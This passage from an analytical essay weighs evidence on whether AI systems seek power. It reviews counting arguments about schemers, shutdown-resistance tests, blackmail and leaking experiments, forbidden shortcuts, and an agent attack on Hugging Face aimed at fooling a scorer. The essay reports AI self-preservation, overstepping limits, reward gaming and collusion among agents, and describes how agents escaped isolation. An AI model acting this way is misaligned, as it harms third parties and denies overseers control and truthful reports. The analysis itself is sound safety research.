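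Defenders of counting answer that the parody relies on counting the wrong things. Many more settings of a network produce a simple function than a complicated one, so if we count settings, we should expect networks to learn the simple rule for addition. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* likewise suggested thinking of training as a random draw from the simple networks that perform well, rather than from all networks that perform well.

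This is a good answer to the parody, but it changes the argument, because once we give simple possibilities more weight, we can no longer judge how likely a bad outcome is by counting the bad possibilities. One critic in the later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess about the coin's chance of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that it is close to 60%. A defender replied that you can weight each possibility by its probability and add them up. That is correct, but it is ordinary forecasting, and the probabilities have to come from knowledge of how training works.

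The comparison with addition has limits too. Test questions about addition are similar to the training questions, and anyone can check the answers. The worry about power is that an AI system will behave well when people are checking but differently when it has a real chance to take over. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that researchers worked hard to find methods that stop networks from merely memorising their examples. Their success doesn't show that the first attempt at training a trustworthy superintelligence will go equally well.

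### Counting schemers

The argument that Belrose and Pope mainly attack comes from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "schemer" to mean an AI system that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith points out that systems with almost any long-term goal could have this motive, whereas a system that performs well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. In the strict version of the argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer because there are "more" of them. He finds a "hazy" version more convincing, in which there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid it. He admits that this version isn't especially principled.

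An ordinary bad goal usually causes bad behaviour in training, so developers can notice and correct it. But if good behaviour now leads to power later, and power helps with nearly every goal, then a system could have nearly any long-term goal and still behave perfectly in training. Many more goals therefore fit the training than would if W were false.

It does so only if scheming would help the system achieve its goals, and Carlsmith doesn't think this is obvious. The system would have to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after training, and expect its goals to survive until it can act on them. He compares the last condition to stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for your favourite charity, while a machine keeps adjusting your brain to make you better at stacking bricks. By the end you might care more about bricks than about the charity.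 If a system isn't powerful enough to escape, it would also have to rely on some later system to share its goals, or at least to return the favour. Training also penalises long-term goals whenever they lead a system to give up rewards now for something later.

One defender of counting accepted a related condition, arguing that an AI system already capable of this kind of strategic deception could pursue any goal by giving the right answers in training, and that most of those goals would be bad. But the game-playing agents in CoinRun are nowhere near capable of such deception, and the defender wasn't sure that today's best language models fit the description well either. If scheming isn't a real possibility for a system, counting its possible goals provides almost no evidence that it is dangerous.

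Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained by ordinary methods. Belrose and Pope suggest 0.1% or less for scheming that emerges spontaneously in future AI systems. Even allowing for the different conditions, their odds differ by a factor of more than 300, or about 25 decibans. Their disagreement does not depend on whether power is useful.

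In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a defender of counting arguments gave what he described as the first numbers to come into his head. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at about one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. He thought the chance might be around 20% if the network had first learned from human writing, and perhaps 50% after further training to make it behave well. He expected almost all the work to go into finding out how the details of training change the odds. The essayist agreed that counting should give some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

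## What does the recorded behaviour of AI systems confirm?

Since 2025, researchers have published many tests in which an AI system could gain something by resisting shutdown, taking resources or breaking a rule. These tests can hardly raise anyone's credence in W, which was already nearly certain. Researchers also usually design the tests so that power is useful. For example, if a model is about to be switched off before it finishes a task, staying on obviously helps it finish. We don't know in advance whether the model will try to stay on, and the result bears on the strong thesis (S) and on the bridging premises between W and H, such as whether AI systems pursue goals and whether anything else they value restrains them.

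Suppose a model disables the program that was going to switch it off. There are at least four possible explanations.

- It has goals beyond the task, and it is keeping itself running as a means to them.
- It is pursuing only the task, and the shutdown is in the way.
- It has misread its instructions, or they conflict.
- It is acting out a scenario, such as a story about a rebellious computer or a puzzle in which the shutdown is an obstacle to get around.

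A single run often does little to separate these explanations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would resist shutdown in 30% of runs if it had goals of its own and in 20% if it had merely misread its instructions. Seeing it resist once multiplies the odds that it has its own goals by 1.5, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would raise the probability of such goals from 50% to 60%. If the model accepts the shutdown instead, the likelihoods are 70% and 80%, and the same person would lower that probability from 50% to about 47%.

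More runs don't help as much as one might hope. If the explanations implied rates of exactly 30% and 20%, seeing resistance in 30 of 100 runs would multiply the odds in favour of the first by about 17. But neither explanation is that precise. Someone who blames misreading can say that models misread these instructions 30% of the time. To separate the explanations, researchers have to change something that would affect resistance differently under each one.

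The instructions are the obvious thing to change. Suppose that clearer instructions have a 90% chance of ending the resistance if the model had misread the old ones, and a 30% chance if it has goals of its own, since such a model might still obey a clear order. If the resistance ends, the odds that the model has goals of its own fall to a third of what they were, and the person who had moved up to 60% drops to 33%.

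### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, it warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched the model off. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of runs. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in Palisade's first trials, o3 interfered with the script in 79 runs out of 100, while Claude and Gemini models almost always let it run.

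Thorstad isn't surprised by the high figures, because Palisade had given the models a task and no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more surprised that asking the models to allow the shutdown didn't always work. The request cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Palisade also tried telling models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Thorstad gives Grok 4's resistance rate after this change as 2%, while Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* says that the rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade sometimes put its instructions in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, and this may explain the difference. If it does, the test is better evidence of which instructions Grok 4 prioritises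 than of whether it wants to keep running.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built their own version of the test and varied what they told the model. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting the model as complying only if it *immediately* asked for the next problem after being told that this would switch it off. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each row.

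| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an order to comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

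The 7% is less worrying than it sounds, because in the other runs the model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, as a conscientious employee might. The clear instructions also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs.

The last two rows are the most informative. A model trying to survive should have resisted most when it faced deletion, but Gemini never resisted in 1,000 such runs, so its true rate of resistance under those instructions is probably below about 0.3%. Such a model would also lose as much by being switched off after the maths test as during it, yet all three models complied every time once the task was done. Both results are much more probable if the models were trying to finish their work under confusing orders than if they were trying to survive.

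Acting out a scenario may also have contributed. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. It did so in 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning. One investigator compared the model to an escape-room player who has just found the key when a voice announces that taking it will end the game. Many players would assume that the announcement was part of the game.

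Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they say their results don't rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs, even in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the test. The two conclude that this environment is too sensitive to wording to provide much evidence for or against self-preservation.

In the discussion under their article, one of the investigators distinguished "narrow" from "general" instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the particular task the model has been given. In the general kind, training has made the model try to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The investigator thought that instruction-following and the narrow kind explained everything they saw. A critic replied that the theory requires only the narrow kind, because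 a model that concludes afresh in every conversation that staying on would help with its current goal will tend to preserve itself in all of them. The critic thought that today's models give more weight to explicit instructions than to this reasoning, and expected that to change as developers train them on longer tasks.

The critic is right that this is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and the test is good evidence that some models act on it. But H is about defying overseers, and in this test a sentence from the overseers stopped the behaviour. The results should therefore make us more confident both that AI systems pursue goals and that something restrains them when they do.

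### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) gives more support to those who expect power-seeking. The company, which makes the Claude models, put each of sixteen models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it, and learned a secret it could use to blackmail him. In another, it could leak confidential documents to a rival firm. Anthropic varied whether the model faced replacement and whether it had a goal that conflicted with the firm's new direction.

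| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflicting goal | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |

The models behaved well in all but one of the runs with neither a threat nor a conflict, so the threats and conflicts caused the misbehaviour.

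GPT-4.1's blackmail looks like narrow goal pursuit, because it stopped when the model no longer had a goal to protect. That explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 4, which still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when Anthropic gave it no goal and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities.

This result doesn't fit the usual argument for instrumental convergence very well either, which is that an agent should try to survive because its goal will otherwise go unachieved. But here a better model with the same priorities would have done the job at least as well. Some models wrote that they didn't believe the emails, which would make resistance reasonable. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that allowed it. Anthropic suspects a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the firm's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

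Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and found that it leaked documents at least sometimes with every one of them. The rate ranged from 2% for a goal about putting ethical principles first to 84% for one about individual autonomy. The experiment shows that a model may do harm for the sake of many different goals, even opposite ones, which matters for safety. This resembles convergence, but the leaking wasn't a way of gaining power, since Anthropic had made it clear that leaking wouldn't increase the model's influence at the firm.

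The models might have been acting out a thriller. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This difference seems to count against play-acting, but Anthropic points out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. A model that is deeply absorbed in a story might also be more likely to call it real.

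Misreading is a less plausible explanation here than in the maths test. When Anthropic added direct orders not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail by Claude Opus 4 fell from 96% to 37%, and leaks fell only from 96% to 75%.

These percentages can't be used to estimate how often models would do such things at work, because Anthropic rewrote the scenarios repeatedly until two of its own models misbehaved, and closed off the harmless ways out. If you keep changing a scenario until a model misbehaves, you will probably succeed whether the tendency is common or rare. This objection is weaker for the other companies' models, because Anthropic didn't adjust the scenarios to suit them and most of them still misbehaved. Anthropic also admits that putting the executive's secret right next to the news of the replacement may have encouraged the models to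 use it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed this study and one other on self-preservation. It rated the evidence as consistent but weak, because the behaviour in both studies could be either a strategy for survival or a simpler reaction to a dramatic scenario.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests by a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models could protect another model from being shut down. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a record of good interactions with the other model. Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing any goal, whereas a Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared without prompts of that kind. The result is hard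 to reconcile with any simple account, because keeping another model running doesn't obviously help a model finish its task or survive. Loyalty of the sort found in human stories seems at least as good an explanation as a plan to gain power.

### When breaking a rule is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoided dramatic stories by giving ten models seven ordinary-looking computing jobs. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or tampering with the controls that would shut a machine down. In most versions a policy document forbade the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%.

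The value of the experiment lies in changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden and useful, official route open | 1.9% |
| Forbidden and useful, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are some of the best evidence so far that models do things because those things are useful. If the models had taken the shortcut out of confusion or habit, making it useless should have made much less difference. But they had permission in both of those conditions, so they weren't defying anyone. The evidence of defiance is in the first two rows, where blocking the official route made rule-breaking about nine times as common. Even then, the models didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, although some may have lacked the skill to do it.

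Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. An audit confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut to complete the task, and in 74 of them the model had tried the official route first. Usually, the agent got stuck and then cheated. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user, and they caution that such behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Only 11 runs showed clear signs that the model suspected it was being tested, though a model could suspect this without writing it down.

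Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, each taking the shortcut in about 17% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The shortcuts would have been useful to all ten models, so usefulness can't explain why only some took them. The difference must come from how the companies trained the models or from what the models could do.

### Does more training make it more common?

Some of the earliest evidence seemed to support the weak instrumental convergence thesis. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires. Larger models' answers more strongly favoured keeping their goals, and the answers of models with more training on human feedback more strongly favoured avoiding shutdown.

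Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, found a less regular pattern. They studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model earns a reward when a program confirms its answer, for example to a mathematics problem. If learning to pursue rewards made models seek power, this stage should have increased power-seeking.

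Each copy answered the same 76 questions about situations that invite deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Before the last two stages of training, 25% of the answers showed such behaviour. The share rose to 38% after preference training, peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, and ended at 12%. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 36% to 22%. The larger model's share was higher both before and after the two stages, which fits the idea that capability makes the behaviour more common, but two models are far too few to establish a trend.

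The drop is more trustworthy than the peak. At the peak, a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers. Since GPT-4o had marked 46% of them as bad, we would expect a judge whose marks were unrelated to GPT-4o's to agree on between 46% and 54%. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers.

Alparslan and colleagues note that getting a maths problem right gives a model little reason to gather resources or preserve itself, so other kinds of reinforcement learning might have the opposite effect. The final model might also have become less likely to express power-seeking reasoning without becoming less inclined to act on it. Their results therefore count against the claim that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking, but they don't show that reinforcement learning makes models safe.

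### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. This time the victim was real, and no experimenter had arranged the opportunity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

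*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. These agents looked for a way to deceive the automatic scorer into giving them a passing score. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

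This evidence rules out some explanations better than the laboratory tests do. The agents are unlikely to have misread their task, because METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside what they had been assigned. A drive for survival doesn't fit well either, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the others could learn from. The agents appear to have pursued a narrow goal, a passing score, by acquiring things useful for many goals, including access, allies and control over the records of their actions.

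Hundreds of agents took part in a serious attack to pass a test when the legitimate route was closed. Passing a test is a small goal, so this counts against the hope that agents with small, temporary goals will be harmless. That hope is natural because Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking include goals that are large in scale or extend far enough into the future. The agents didn't try to disempower humanity, so the catastrophic version of S gets much less support than the claim that agents sometimes seize what they need.

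How far the incident should raise Ruth's credence in H depends on how she understands H. If H means that some AI agents will sometimes seek power against their overseers' wishes, an attack like this comes close to confirming it. If H means that most capable agents will do so, one incident is much weaker evidence. In a million agent runs, there will almost certainly be an incident to report whether the rate of serious misconduct is one in 100 or one in 10,000. To tell these rates apart, she would need to know how many agents had a similar opportunity and didn't take it. At least one agent identified the attack as malicious and refused to take part, as a reader of the online version of *Brief independent investigation* pointed out.

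METR describes its conclusions as provisional. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the roughly 1,300 records were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

### What is good behaviour worth?

If resistance to shutdown is evidence for S, acceptance of shutdown in the same test must be evidence against it. The Claude and Gemini models that let Palisade's script run are therefore some evidence against S, as are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which never took a forbidden shortcut in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment. Each model in that experiment had 21 runs in which the official route was blocked. A model that broke the rules at the average rate of 17.6% would have only about a 2% chance of getting through all 21 without doing so. The two clean records are thus good evidence that these models are less inclined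 than the average model to cheat in situations like these.

A model's statement about what it would do is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. For example, when Thorstad asked, GPT-4o said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research.

A model that would never do such a thing would give this answer, but so would nearly any model that has learned what people like to hear. If the first kind would refuse 99% of the time and the second 95%, a refusal multiplies the odds that the model is of the first kind by only 1.04. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o used blackmail in 15% of the runs that gave it both a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement. Other models in that study wrote that an action was unethical before taking it.

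GPT-4o did nothing that counted as blackmail in 85% of Anthropic's blackmail runs, and those runs are better evidence of its restraint than any of its answers to Thorstad.

Most of the good behaviour on record comes from situations in which the system had no opportunity to gain power. A chatbot explaining a recipe cannot take over anything, so it will behave the same way whether or not it would seize power if it could. The likelihoods are therefore equal, the Bayes factor is 1, and even a million such conversations leave the odds unchanged.

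Good behaviour starts to count against S when the model could have gained something by misbehaving, was able to misbehave, and had no special reason to hold back on that occasion. The last condition is hard to meet, because an agent waiting for a better chance would also behave well when it had little to gain or suspected a test. Such an agent is almost as likely as an honest one to behave well throughout the tests we can safely run.

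This point also limits what a defender of S can conclude from bad behaviour. If good behaviour in small tests is almost no evidence because clever agents would hide their intentions, then bad behaviour in the same tests must come from agents that don't hide what they are doing. Overseers have a better chance of catching and retraining those agents.
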